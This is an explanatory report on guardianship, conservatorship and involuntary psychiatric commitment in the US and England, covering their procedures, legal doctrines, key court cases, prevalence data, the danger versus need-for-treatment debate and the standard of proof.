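# Guardianship, conservatorship and involuntary commitment as precedents for protective confinement

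## What are guardianship, conservatorship and civil commitment?

Guardianship, conservatorship and civil commitment are legal procedures through which a state takes away an adult's power to make decisions, or their physical freedom, for reasons other than punishment. The reason is usually safety: dementia, an intellectual disability or a mental illness has left someone unable to manage alone, and a relative, doctor or official fears that the person will come to harm. In this report, protective confinement means any restriction of an adult's movement or choices on the ground that it keeps the person safe.

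A guardian is someone a court appoints to make personal decisions, such as where to live and which medical treatment to accept, for an adult the court has found unable to make them. In most US states, a conservator manages the adult's money, but in California a conservator may also make personal decisions. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment*, like much American writing, uses "guardianship" for both arrangements, which makes them hard to count.

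Civil commitment is confinement that an authority orders outside the criminal law, usually in a psychiatric hospital. It tends to start with an emergency hold, a short detention for psychiatric evaluation that begins before any court hearing. Commitment puts the person in a locked ward, often for days or weeks, whereas a guardianship can last for decades while the person lives at home. The two can overlap, because a guardian with the power to decide where the person lives may move them into a care home.

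### A guardianship from petition to review

Suppose an 82-year-old widow has dementia, lives alone and has stopped paying her bills. Her son petitions the local court; if she had no family, a public agency could do so. *Adult Guardianships*, written by Uekert and Van Duizend for the National Center for State Courts in 2011, describes what should follow. The court protects her right to a fair procedure and arranges an investigation into how much she can still decide for herself. A judge who finds her incapacitated appoints a guardian, perhaps the son, and writes an order stating what the guardian's powers cover and how long they last. The guardian answers to the court, which can widen or narrow the order, remove a guardian who neglects the job, or end the guardianship if she regains capacity. Lawyers call ending it for that reason restoration of rights.

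Guardianship can be plenary or limited. Plenary guardianship transfers every decision the law allows a court to transfer. According to Uekert and Van Duizend, the person loses the right to manage money, buy or sell property, sign contracts, consent to medical treatment, marry and vote, among other things. Limited guardianship transfers only the decisions named in the order, so they describe it as the preferred form. They also describe any guardianship as a last resort, after milder tools such as a joint bank account or a durable power of attorney, a document in which a person names someone to act for them if they can no longer act for themselves.

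Actual proceedings can be much less careful than this. A committee of Utah's Judicial Council complained in 2009 that courts removed an adult's right to decide "with all the procedural rigor of processing a traffic ticket". Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scan of the Legal, Policy, and Practice Context and Considerations* that a guardianship needs court monitoring for as long as it lasts, whereas almost every other lawsuit ends with the judgment.

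### From a telephone call to a commitment order

Commitment moves much faster. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) describes the procedure in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Suppose a woman there hears her brother, who has a psychotic illness, say he is going to kill himself. She calls a public hotline, where a government delegate decides whether her account justifies an evaluation. The delegate may refuse if, for instance, the caller did not hear the threat firsthand, but delegates approve 84% of calls. Police officers and physicians can skip this step and certify a case themselves. In the paper's sample, friends and family made 48.8% of the referrals, police officers 22.5% and medical professionals 17.5%.

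The police then take the brother to a hospital emergency department. A physician, who need not be a psychiatrist, talks to him and his sister and decides whether mental illness makes him a danger to himself or others. If so, the hospital may keep him for up to five days on that physician's judgment alone. To keep him longer, doctors must petition the county court, and the hearing usually takes place 3.3 days after the physician's decision. A magistrate can add 20 days, and later extensions last 90 or 180 days. He will almost certainly leave with a referral to outpatient care, but he doesn't have to follow it.

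Other states follow the same outline with different time limits. According to *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions*, all fifty states allow an initial hold, typically of 24 to 72 hours, and a court holds a preliminary hearing within five to seven days if the hospital seeks a short-term order. The usual grounds are danger to oneself, danger to others and grave disability, meaning that a mental disorder leaves the person unable to meet basic needs such as food and shelter. Whether a state should have to show danger, or only a need for treatment, is an old dispute. Lee and Cohen (2021), in *Incidences of Involuntary Psychiatric Detentions in 25 U.S. States*, found that some statutes allow holds of up to about 30 days. They also note that a hold can end in release, in commitment, or with the person agreeing to stay as a voluntary patient.

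State laws cap a single order for longer commitment at anything from 14 days to one year, but courts can renew the orders indefinitely, according to *Involuntary commitment* (Widra, 2026), written for the Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group that opposes the practice. Widra also describes a much harsher form, in which at least 20 states and the federal government confine people who have finished a prison sentence for a sexual offence. Over 6,000 people are currently held this way. The state must show a qualifying conviction and a mental condition that makes new sexual offences highly probable. A professional or a committee usually evaluates the prisoner before release, but a prosecutor can file the petition without a medical finding. A civil trial follows, and the law typically sets no maximum term.

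In England, a care home that confines a resident who lacks the mental capacity to agree must seek authorisation from the local authority under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, even if the resident does not object. European human-rights law treats such confinement as a deprivation of liberty, which must be lawful and open to review. *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court decision* (2026), from 39 Essex Chambers, estimates that the law regarded about 400,000 people in England and Wales as confined in health and care settings. That figure relies on a test that the UK Supreme Court set aside in June in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026).

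| Regime | Who decides | On what ground | For how long at first | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardianship or conservatorship | A judge, on a petition from family or a public agency | Inability to make personal or financial decisions | As the order says; often years | The same court, which monitors the guardian |
| Emergency hold | A physician, after a call from family, police or a clinician | Danger to self or others, or grave disability, because of mental disorder | Typically 24–72 hours; up to 5 days in Pennsylvania | A court, if the hospital wants more time |
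| Longer civil commitment | A judge or magistrate; physicians in some states | The same grounds, still present after the hold | 14 days to a year, depending on the state | The court, at each renewal |
| Commitment after a prison sentence | A court, on a prosecutor's petition | A sexual offence plus a mental condition that makes another highly probable | Usually no maximum | The court |
| Authorised confinement in English care homes | The local authority, at the care home's request | The resident cannot consent, and confinement is in the resident's best interests and necessary to prevent harm | Up to 12 months | The local authority; the Court of Protection if someone challenges it |

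These regimes are worth studying as precedents because all of them, except commitment after a prison sentence, allow one party to restrict a person for that person's own good. The restricting party, or the court that authorized it, also judges whether the restriction is still needed.

### Parens patriae and police power

The legal authority for guardianship, conservatorship and civil commitment rests on two old doctrines. Parens patriae, Latin for "parent of the country", comes from English common law. The physicians Testa and West explain that it gives the government a responsibility to step in for citizens who cannot act in their own best interest. Police power is the state's power to protect the public from harm. According to the book chapter *Legal Authority and Limitations* (2007), police-power commitments are based on a finding of dangerousness, and parens patriae commitments on criteria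 such as inability to care for oneself.

The widow's guardianship is a clear case of parens patriae, since she threatens nobody. Confining a man after his sentence ends to protect possible victims is an exercise of police power. The suicidal brother's case is harder to classify because he is dangerous only to himself, and a court could issue the same order on either ground.

The amount of protection a person gets has traditionally depended on which route the court takes. According to the State of Minnesota's account of commitment law, the traditional view is that when the state acts as a parent, commitment is simpler, there are fewer safeguards, and the test is what would be good for the person. When the state acts against danger, the law requires more procedure and makes commitment harder to obtain. On this view, calling a restriction protective makes it easier to impose. But a locked ward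 restricts a person just as much when the motive is kindness, and officials can be wrong about what is good for someone, even if people seem to need less defence against a state that is on their side.

This is more worrying because the categories overlap. *Legal Authority and Limitations* notes that it is often hard to tell where one type of commitment ends and another begins, or where guardianship ends and commitment begins, and finds the same benevolent paternalism in all of them. If the same facts fit either label, a petitioner has a reason to choose the one that requires less proof.

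More procedure also does harm, because some people who need help get it late or never. SAMHSA's *Legal Tools Throughout the Behavioral Health Care Continuum* (2026), a paper for the US agency responsible for mental health and addiction services, describes a balance in which intervening too aggressively is an abuse of power and leaving a very ill person without care is neglect.

The US Supreme Court has narrowed the gap between the two doctrines. Since *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a state that wants to commit a psychiatric patient, even if its motive is care, must produce clear and convincing evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". Committed patients also have constitutional protection inside the hospital. The Congressional Research Service's *Involuntary Civil Commitment* discusses their rights to safe conditions, freedom of movement and basic training.

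### How many people these regimes cover

Nobody knows exactly how many American adults have a guardian. The usual figure is 1.3 million open cases, which the National Center for State Courts estimated in 2016. Teaster and colleagues call this the best available estimate but warn that it rests on varying reports from selected states. In *Limitations of "official" statistics*, the centre itself answers "We do not know" to the question of how many cases are open.

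For an earlier estimate, made in 2011, Uekert and Van Duizend could find only four jurisdictions able to report their open adult guardianships for 2008: Vermont, Arkansas, Ohio and the District of Columbia. Together these had 664 cases per 100,000 adults, which comes to 1.5 million if the whole country has the same rate. There is little reason to think it does, since the District had 362 per 100,000 and Ohio 453, while Vermont and Arkansas each had more than 1,400. Uekert and Van Duizend therefore gave a possible range from under 1 million to over 3 million. The drop from 1.5 million to 1.3 million also doesn't mean that guardianship became rarer, because the 2011 estimate left out conservatorships and the later one includes them, at least as Justice in Aging, a legal advocacy group for older people, describes it.

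There are no national figures for how many guardianship orders are plenary, why courts made them or how many have ended in restoration of rights, largely because of how courts keep records. Court software tracks a lawsuit from filing to judgment, but most of a guardianship happens after the judgment. Teaster and colleagues found that clerks in some states code a case as "closed" when the guardian is appointed, which is when the court's duty of oversight begins. Some jurisdictions also reward judges for closing cases quickly. Other courts file adult guardianships with those of children or with the estates of the dead, and many counties keep records that can't be searched at the state level. Someone would have to read the petitions one by one to recover the details.

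The usual figure for commitment is 1.2 million involuntary hospitalisations a year, which Emanuel and colleagues base on work by Lee and Cohen. Lee and Cohen searched state health and court websites and found 591,402 emergency detentions in 2014 in 24 states that held 51.9% of the population, or 357 per 100,000 people. Applying that rate to some 330 million US residents gives about 1.2 million. But a detention may end in release after an examination, so "hospitalisations" probably overstates what they counted. The count also includes repeat detentions of the same person. Distinct individuals made up about 90% of the emergency total in Colorado and 78% in Florida. If the country resembles those two states, the number of people detained each year is nearer 0.9 to 1.1 million.

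Other errors produce undercounts. Colorado's totals left out holds in hospitals not officially designated to receive such patients, and when the state began collecting them it found 18,701 in eight months of 2018. Emanuel and colleagues remark that the rate of 357 nearly equals the 350 per 100,000 in state and federal prisons. The comparison is loose, because the prison figure counts people inside at one time, while the 357 covers a year of mostly short stays.

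A newer study, *Involuntary Inpatient Civil Commitment* (2025), by Mustafa Karakus of the research firm Westat and colleagues, covers more states, but its figures are no more certain. The researchers gathered data for 32 states and the District of Columbia from 2010 to 2022. Rates averaged about 214 commitments per 100,000 people and ranged from 13.5 in Tennessee to 876 in Florida, according to Psychiatric News' *Civil Commitment Rates Vary Dramatically Across States* (2025). The researchers attribute most of that spread to how states define and collect the numbers. Health departments, for example, reported significantly higher rates than courts did. The researchers obtained no data for 18 states, and officials in seven of those said that no state office was tracking commitments. David Cohen, who co-wrote the 2021 study, said in *Ethical Concerns About Surge of Involuntary Psychiatric Detention,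 Lack of Data* (2021) that anyone can look up how many people the police arrest and for what, but no one can look up the same information about people the police take to a hospital against their will.

The trend in rates is a little clearer than the level. Karakus and colleagues found significant increases in nine states and the District of Columbia, stable rates in the other 23 states studied, and no significant decreases. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) attributes rising psychiatric hospitalisation in several states to new legislation prompted partly by concern about homelessness. That is plausible, but the counts are so poor that it is hard to tell the effect of a new law from a change in record-keeping.

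## Must a person be dangerous before being committed, or only in need of treatment?

A court can commit a person for being dangerous, for being unable to meet basic needs, or simply for being ill and likely to benefit from treatment. The ground determines whether it can commit, for example, a man with schizophrenia who sleeps in a park, eats little, threatens nobody and refuses medication. Under a need-for-treatment law, the court can commit him immediately. Under a strict danger law, it cannot commit him until he does or threatens something harmful. Under a grave-disability law, the decision depends on how badly he is failing to feed and shelter himself.

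In the early United States, doctors decided who needed a psychiatric hospital. By the end of the 1970s, according to *Balancing autonomy and beneficence at the time of psychiatric discharge*, every state allowed involuntary commitment only for people likely to endanger themselves or others, or unable to care for themselves. In the past few years, some states have started to widen the grounds again.

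### The older laws and California's reform

The American colonies had almost no public hospitals, and families cared for their mentally ill relatives. A New York statute of 1788 allowed justices to lock up only the "furiously mad" who might be dangerous if left at large. *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, describes how the grounds for commitment loosened as states built asylums. By 1860 an Illinois law let a husband have his wife committed. By 1971 a Wisconsin court could commit anyone who was mentally ill and "a proper subject for custody and treatment". The state defined mental illness as disease that made a person require care for their own welfare or the community's, which was close to circular because the definition already included a need for care.

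It is unclear how common such laws were. *Homelessness, Grave Disability, and Mental Health Legislation* (2026) describes danger as the criterion in most places before 1967, but the Wisconsin judges found that many statutes of their time allowed commitment on "a wide range of showings" of mental illness.

Loose grounds made it easy to commit people for bad reasons. Hart (1974), in *Civil Commitment of the Mentally Ill in California*, recounts the case of a Polish immigrant in Chicago who accused her building's janitor of stealing money. The janitor told the police that she and her husband were insane. The couple spoke little English and had no lawyer at their hearing. The authorities sent both to a state hospital, where the husband, a former concentration-camp prisoner, hanged himself in the sixth week. Hart calls this an extreme case. He also cites a woman whom Arizona took into custody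 in 1912 for a mental condition that officials blamed on bathing in cold water during her period, and who was still in the state hospital 59 years later.

California's legislature passed the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act in 1967 after studying the state's commitment system for two years. The Act, which took effect in July 1969, ended indefinite commitment and limited involuntary treatment to people who, because of a mental disorder, were dangerous to themselves or others or were gravely disabled, meaning unable to provide for their own food, clothing or shelter. The grave disability standard allowed involuntary treatment of people who were neither violent nor suicidal, and other states soon copied it.

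### Lessard's test of immediate harm

A lawsuit changed Wisconsin's law. In October 1971 two police officers took Alberta Lessard from outside her home to a Milwaukee mental health centre. A county judge signed three orders extending her detention, and nobody told her about any of them. At her hearing on 24 November, a hospital psychiatrist testified that she had no present suicidal tendencies. The only evidence that she had attempted suicide 26 days earlier was hearsay. She offered to accept outpatient treatment if the judge let her go home. He committed her for 30 more days and gave no reason except that she was mentally ill.

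The federal court kept Wisconsin's wording about custody and treatment but read a requirement of danger into it. The state had to prove an "extreme likelihood" that the person would do "immediate harm" to himself or others if left free, and the prediction had to rest on a recent act, attempt or threat. The judges also required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard that the U.S. Supreme Court later declined to impose.

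A person with heart disease may refuse to enter a hospital, and the judges thought a person with a mental illness should have the same choice unless the state could prove that the illness left them unable to decide. They also distrusted psychiatric diagnosis, and quoted an article by Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl, who argued that its categories were so vague that a diagnostician could fit "almost any person he wishes" into them. Commitment also had serious consequences. It could take away a Wisconsin resident's right to vote, drive, marry or sit on a jury, and each year 85.1 of every 1,000 patients in the state's mental institutions died, compared with 9.7 per 1,000 in its general population. The judges conceded that patients were older on average, so the difference in death rates overstates the effect of confinement.

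This argument has a gap. If the right to refuse hospitalization depends on being able to decide, someone whose illness has destroyed that ability has a weaker claim to be left alone, even if they are not about to hurt anybody. The test of immediate harm did not help such a person.

*Lessard* was a district court decision, so it directly governed only Wisconsin, and its legal standing was uncertain for years. The Treatment Advocacy Center, which favours broader commitment laws, says the Supreme Court vacated the judgment twice before the district court reinstated it in 1976.

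### What the Supreme Court decided in O'Connor v. Donaldson

Kenneth Donaldson's father thought his son had delusions. In January 1957 a Florida judge found that Donaldson had paranoid schizophrenia and committed him to the state hospital at Chattahoochee, which kept him for nearly 15 years. It is hard to see any protective purpose in the facts of the U.S. Supreme Court case *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975). Donaldson had never harmed anyone or been suicidal, and he had earned his own living for some 14 years before his commitment. In 1963 a halfway house offered to take him. The hospital's superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, replied that he would release Donaldson only to his parents, who were too old and infirm to look after him, and never told them about the offer. A college friend asked four times between 1964 and 1968 to take responsibility for him, and O'Connor refused each time.

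For long periods Donaldson lived in a room with 60 patients, many of them under criminal commitment. O'Connor called this "milieu therapy", but his staff conceded in court that the phrase was a euphemism for keeping Donaldson in the hospital. O'Connor testified that he had doubted Donaldson could adjust to life outside, but he couldn't remember why. Soon after O'Connor retired, the hospital supported Donaldson's release, and Donaldson immediately found a job in hotel administration. A jury awarded him $38,500 against O'Connor and another member of staff.

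The Supreme Court agreed unanimously that O'Connor had violated Donaldson's right to liberty, but sent the question of damages back to a lower court. It held that a state may not confine, "without more", a nondangerous person who can survive safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing family or friends. It added that someone with a mental illness may choose to live at home even if an institution would be more comfortable, and that even a commitment that was lawful at the start must end when the reason for it no longer exists.

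The words "without more" limit the holding. The jury had found that Donaldson was harmless and that the hospital had given him no treatment, so the justices only had to decide whether a state may hold a harmless person without treating him. They expressly declined to say whether it may confine a nondangerous person in order to treat him. They also defined danger broadly, writing in a footnote that a person is "dangerous to himself" if he is helpless to avoid the hazards of freedom, even when there is no risk of suicide.

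Many readers have nevertheless taken the case to mean that the Constitution requires a person to be dangerous before being committed. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* still summarises it that way. *Donaldson revisited* (1998) calls this a misreading, because the Court ruled on indefinite custody, not on what a state must show to commit someone. It blames this misreading for a shift towards protecting the public at the expense of caring for severely ill people. In a note written at the time, *Constitutional Law—Due Process—Civil Commitment*, Burnstein also read the holding narrowly, as a rule against confining a person who is not dangerous in a hospital that provides only custodial care.

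The text of the opinion supports this narrower reading. A law that required only a need for treatment might still fail in court. Chief Justice Burger wrote separately to defend the states' power over people who cannot function in society, but he also wrote that confining someone merely because the state was willing to treat them, regardless of their ability to function, would raise "the gravest of constitutional problems".

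Later courts have mostly used *O'Connor* as a test of whether a person can live safely outside an institution. Alaska's supreme court drew on it when it allowed the commitment of people too incapacitated to live safely outside a controlled environment. *Wisconsin Supreme Court Reverses "Dangerousness" Finding*, in Prison Legal News, describes a 2020 case in which a witness said that a man with schizophrenia couldn't care for himself because he had no job, depended on disability payments and lived with relatives. The Wisconsin court cited *O'Connor* and reversed the finding that he was dangerous. Living with relatives was the sort of help that the U.S. Supreme Court meant in its 1975 *O'Connor* ruling, although the witness had offered it as proof of incapacity.

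### Liberty and untreated illness

Hart quotes the Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz, who argued that commitment is a legal problem because it takes away freedom, whatever the doctors' motives. Dershowitz added that most people can be fairly sure they will never be accused of a serious crime, and asked whether they can be as sure they will never be committed. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz went further and thought that even voluntary admission was often coercive, because the hospital in effect tells the patient that if he won't sign the form, someone else will sign another one.

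The best-known reply came from Darold Treffert, a Wisconsin psychiatrist, in *Dying with Their Rights On* (Treffert, 1974). He compared lawyers' concern for procedure with the satisfaction of doctors whose patient dies with perfectly balanced electrolytes. He wrote that growing numbers of psychotic patients were dying while the law scrupulously protected their liberties, and he blamed *Lessard*'s requirement of immediate harm. His article names one such patient, Rene. A case like hers can show that a strict test sometimes leads to a death, but not how often, or how many people the same test spared from pointless confinement.

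More systematic evidence comes from a study described in *Beyond Patient Characteristics* (2023), a review of what drives involuntary admission. People with a first episode of psychosis went untreated for about five months longer, on average, where the law requires danger for commitment. But places with and without such laws also differ in how easily people can get ordinary psychiatric care, so the legal wording may explain only part of the gap.

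Washington State's supreme court accepted a form of the argument about delay in *In re LaBelle* (1986). A later *Final Bill Report* from the state legislature quotes the court's view that stepping in before a crisis lets the state provide care that "could break the cycle and restore the individual to satisfactory functioning". This holds only if the hospital's treatment works on people who don't want it. Burger wrote in his *O'Connor* opinion that uncooperative patients cannot benefit from therapy and that cure rates are low. He therefore defended sheltered custody for people who can't cope, rather than treatment, as the basis of the state's power.

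### What happened when states changed the wording

Washington is the most closely studied example. Its 1973 law defined grave disability as danger of serious physical harm from failing to provide for one's essential needs (Durham and Carr, 1985). It also replaced indefinite commitment with successive periods of 72 hours, 14 days and 90 days, followed by renewable periods of 180 days. In 1979 the legislature loosened the law by expanding the definition of "gravely disabled" and adding destruction of property to the clause on likely harm, according to *Beyond Deinstitutionalization* (1982).

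*Implications of Need-for-Treatment Laws* (1985) compared commitments in the two years on either side of the revision. Commitments increased substantially, and courts became more likely to base them on grave disability than on danger, even when the patient had behaved violently. Pierce, Durham and Fisher (1985) found an abrupt increase in involuntary admissions to the state hospitals after the revision, and a smaller decrease in voluntary admissions. The type of patient did not appear to change.

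The most important result may be that voluntary patients virtually disappeared from the state hospitals, which *Legal Intervention in Civil Commitment* (Durham and Pierce, 1986) found using hospital data and the records of commitment authorities in the state's two largest counties. *The impact of public policy and publicity on admissions* adds that people who had previously entered voluntarily became more likely to be admitted involuntarily. The law was meant to reach people who refused care, but it also worsened the legal position of people who had been willing to accept it. One of the two state hospitals capped admissions, and committed patients probably took the available beds because the hospitals had less freedom to turn them away.

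The law wasn't the only cause of the increase. Before the revision, a state hospital had refused voluntary admission to a person who was later charged with murder. A year before the new standards took effect, involuntary admissions rose in the county where the killing happened. The old wording evidently let clinicians and officials there commit more people once they became more afraid of the consequences of turning someone away.

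Opponents of need-for-treatment laws cited Washington's experience to predict a surge of inappropriate commitments elsewhere. *Need-for-treatment criteria for involuntary civil commitment* (1992) used admission and census data from state hospitals in eight states that added such criteria between 1975 and 1990, and found little reason to expect a surge. This makes Washington look unusual, perhaps because of the murder. But a state hospital can only admit as many people as it has beds for, and a total that combines voluntary and involuntary patients would hide a switch from one to the other like Washington's. The comparison is therefore better evidence that hospitals weren't overwhelmed than that no one was committed because of the new criteria.

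Strict laws are also applied more loosely than their wording suggests. *Effects of the Dangerousness Standard in Civil Commitment* (1987) examined a large statewide sample under a danger standard and found that many of the people the courts committed were not violent, and that many respondents were not alleged to have behaved dangerously. This partly answers Treffert, since harmless but very ill people were still being hospitalised. It also means the standard gave them less protection from commitment than some might have expected. *Empirical Analyses of Civil Commitment* (1977) reports Warren's finding that in California the ground officials cited under the 1967 Act varied with the stage of the case.

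Together these studies suggest that the people deciding often choose first who needs a hospital and then find a legal ground that fits. Changing the law's wording in Washington altered the number of commitments and the reasons courts gave for them, but there is little evidence that it brought in a different kind of patient. The studies are roughly forty years old, though, and none tested an extension to addiction, which would bring in people the older laws mostly left out.

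### The grounds are widening again

By 2020 only Alabama, Delaware, the District of Columbia, Maryland and New York had no provision for committing people who could not meet their basic needs because of mental illness, according to *Homelessness, Grave Disability, and Mental Health Legislation*. Courts had repeatedly upheld such provisions, usually by tying them to harm. In *LaBelle*, for example, the state had to show a substantial risk of serious physical harm, but that harm could come from "passive behavior" rather than an act. Recent laws expand the list of basic needs that count.

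California's Senate Bill 43, enacted in 2023, made severe substance use disorder, including chronic alcoholism, a basis for commitment. It also extended grave disability beyond food, clothing and shelter to cover people who cannot provide for their personal safety or necessary medical care. The medical-care clause comes closest to the old need-for-treatment standard, because a person who refuses a doctor's advice may now seem unable to obtain care. In 2020 the state auditor examined three counties and found no reason to broaden the criteria, but did find a shortage of treatment. Committed people waited an average of 345 days for a state hospital bed, and only 9% of those with five or more short holds were enrolled in intensive outpatient programmes. Los Angeles and other counties delayed implementing the new law, citing a lack of facilities and fear of lawsuits.

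New York City had tried something similar in 1987, when it began to hospitalise homeless people whom it judged to be in serious danger of harming themselves in the foreseeable future. One of them was Joyce Brown, who lived on a Manhattan street, shouted at passers-by and sometimes burned the money they gave her. A trial judge found the city's evidence insufficient, but an appeal court applied the same standard to the same behaviour and disagreed. The hospital released her after 84 days, before a further appeal. Sam Tsemberis, who directed the city's programme from 1988, later recalled that people kept returning to the street, usually to the same spot, because they had no housing to go to.

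In 2022 the state's mental health office advised clinicians that serious self-neglect could justify removal to a hospital without any recent dangerous act, and the mayor, Eric Adams, ordered city staff to act accordingly. Police officers made 7,060 such transports in 2024 and clinicians made 758. Hospitals admitted 58% of the people transported and released the rest after treatment. About half of the transports started in private homes and only about 10% in public spaces. More than half of the people transported were Black, compared with 23% of the city's residents. *Homelessness, Grave Disability, and Mental Health Legislation* takes these figures as a sign that the policy missed its target. That may be right, but 64% of the officers' transports followed emergency calls, and the police would presumably have made many of those under any policy.

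The state then changed the statute itself in May 2025. A "likelihood to result in serious harm" now includes a substantial risk of physical harm to someone whose mental illness makes them "unable or unwilling" to provide for essentials such as food, shelter, necessary medical care or personal safety. The word "unwilling" will probably cause disputes, because *O'Connor* protects people who can survive safely but choose to live in a way that alarms others.

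Federal policy now pushes in the same direction. Executive Order 14321, which President Trump signed in July 2025, proposes to restore public order by moving homeless people into long-term institutions through "the appropriate use of civil commitment". Restoring public order is a police-power aim, though the order also promises humane treatment. Most homeless people would not meet any existing ground for commitment. A federal count released in December 2024 found serious mental illness in about 20% of the homeless population and chronic substance use disorders in about 15%.

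The order cannot change the legal tests, which states and courts set. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises health-care providers, reviewed the order a year after it was issued and found that the government had not sued to overturn any of the precedents criticized in it. The order's influence comes through money, as federal agencies have started to write its priorities into the conditions for housing and homelessness grants worth billions of dollars, although those conditions may face legal challenges. A bill in Congress, H.R. 8452, would create federal commitment for people who endanger public safety, but it is still in committee. Oregon has joined New York and California in making commitment easier, and the firm finds that all three have generally done so without funding enough treatment to match.

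Counts of commitments are so poor that no one can yet say how many people New York, California and Oregon have committed who would have stayed free under the old wording of their laws.

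## How certain must the decision-maker be?

A judge deciding whether someone meets a state's legal grounds for commitment may confine a person who would have been safe at home, or release a person who then dies or hurts someone else. With the same evidence, the judge can make one of these mistakes less often only by making the other more often. The standard of proof, which is how sure the judge must be before ordering confinement, sets the balance between them.

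American courts use three main standards of proof. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, the plaintiff wins on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. Wrongly making the defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly denying the plaintiff's claim, so the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and society accepts that some guilty people will go free. Courts have used the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, in fraud and deportation cases. Courts attach no numbers to these standards, but lawyers often put the middle one at about 75% and the criminal one at 90% or more.

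### Addington v. Texas

Texas had already committed Frank Addington to mental hospitals ten times, three of them indefinitely, when police arrested him in December 1975 for threatening his mother. She petitioned for another indefinite commitment. At trial, two psychiatrists testified that he had psychotic schizophrenia and was probably dangerous. Addington admitted that he was ill and did not dispute the evidence that he had threatened his parents, assaulted people in hospital and damaged property, but he argued that this was not enough to show that he was probably dangerous. The judge told the jury to look for "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, and the jury committed him. Addington appealed, arguing that the state should have had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence, a lower standard than the jury had been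 given, would have been enough.

In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both positions without dissent. Chief Justice Burger's opinion first explained why a preponderance is too little. Commitment takes away a person's liberty and can leave a stigma. Everyone behaves oddly at times, and a jury might commit someone because of a few strange episodes. Burger saw no clear benefit to Texas from a lower standard, since its own law gave it no interest in confining people who were not ill or not dangerous. He concluded that the individual should not bear the same risk of error as the state when a mistake would hurt the individual much more.

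Burger also rejected the criminal standard. Commitment is not punishment, he wrote, and courts should be slow to use "beyond a reasonable doubt" outside criminal law. A criminal jury decides whether someone did a particular thing, whereas a commitment court interprets the facts with the help of psychiatrists. Psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to remove reasonable doubt. He added that wrongly releasing a very ill person also harms that person, and he expected continuing professional review and the concern of family and friends to bring mistaken commitments to light.

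The Court therefore set clear and convincing evidence as the minimum and left states free to require more. The jury at Addington's trial had already applied a standard that high, so he gained little from the ruling.

The argument from psychiatric uncertainty is the weakest part of the opinion. If nobody can be sure that a person is dangerous, that is a reason to doubt the prediction, and a lower standard of proof makes the patient bear the risk that it is wrong. Burger argued that a standard no state could meet would leave desperately ill people without care, but about a dozen jurisdictions already used the criminal standard, and he did not show that commitment had become impossible in any of them. Rein (2021), in *Clear but Unconvincing*, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt and left experts and legislatures to deal with the unreliability of psychiatric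 opinion.

Burger's claim that wrongful commitments can be corrected later fits badly with *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, which the Court had decided only four years earlier. In that case, neither doctors nor a concerned friend had corrected the mistake for years. Family concern doesn't always help the patient. Addington's mother, for example, was the one trying to commit him. In the 132 North Carolina cases studied in *Reformed Commitment Procedures* (Hiday 1977), relatives had filed about three-quarters of the petitions. Families could still be a safeguard, however. *Judicial Decisions in Civil Commitment* (Hiday 1983) found that when a relative told the court they wanted the person back, judges declined to commit in 23 of 28 cases. Burger cited no evidence on how often hospitals discovered and released people whom courts had wrongly committed.

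Burger also treated some mistaken commitments as less serious than others. *Addington v. Texas*, a legal commentary named after the case, points out that he thought confining a healthy person did only harm, but that someone who was ill and not dangerous might benefit from being committed by mistake. The harm of a wrongful confinement therefore depended partly on whether the treatment helped.

### The break-even probability

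Burger was weighing the harm of one mistake against the harm of the other, and simple arithmetic shows how much the required certainty depends on the size of each. Let p be the probability that a person will suffer or cause serious harm if left free. Let L be the harm of wrongly confining someone who would have been safe, and H the harm of wrongly releasing someone who was not.

If the judge confines the person, there is a probability of 1 − p that this was a mistake, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. If the judge releases the person, the expected cost is p × H. Confinement is the better choice when

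p × H > (1 − p) × L

Adding p × L to both sides gives p × (L + H) > L, and so

p > L / (L + H)

If wrongful confinement and wrongful release are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, which is the preponderance standard. If wrongful confinement is three times as bad, the threshold is 3/4. If wrongful release is twenty times as bad, it is 1/21, or about 0.05. A judge with these last weights would confine 20 people who would have been safe in order to protect one who would not.

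Suppose three judges hear the same three cases and agree on the evidence. They put the chance of serious harm at 10% for the first person, 30% for the second and 60% for the third.

| How the judge weighs the two mistakes | Threshold | 10% risk | 30% risk | 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful confinement is three times as bad | 75% | Release | Release | Release |
| Equally bad | 50% | Release | Release | Confine |
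| Wrongful release is twenty times as bad | about 5% | Confine | Confine | Confine |

Only the judge who weighs the mistakes equally treats the three people differently. The judge who puts most weight on safety would release someone only on evidence that the risk was below 5%, and a person whose family has just called the police will rarely look that safe. That judge weighs the mistakes at twenty to one, and many people would go further, saying that a preventable death is more than twenty times as bad as three unnecessary weeks in hospital. Once a judge accepts a ratio like that, better evidence will change few decisions.

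The formula makes confinement look better than it is because it assumes that confining someone always prevents the harm. If confinement works only half the time, H counts at half its value and the 5% threshold rises to 9%. The formula also leaves out what people who really were in danger lose by being confined, and counting that loss would raise the threshold further.

The two errors may also affect decision-makers unequally. Hiday observed that the press reports the few released patients who commit violent acts, while hardly anyone notices the many who are harmless. A psychiatrist who will be blamed for a death but not for an unnecessary admission has a personal reason to set H very high.

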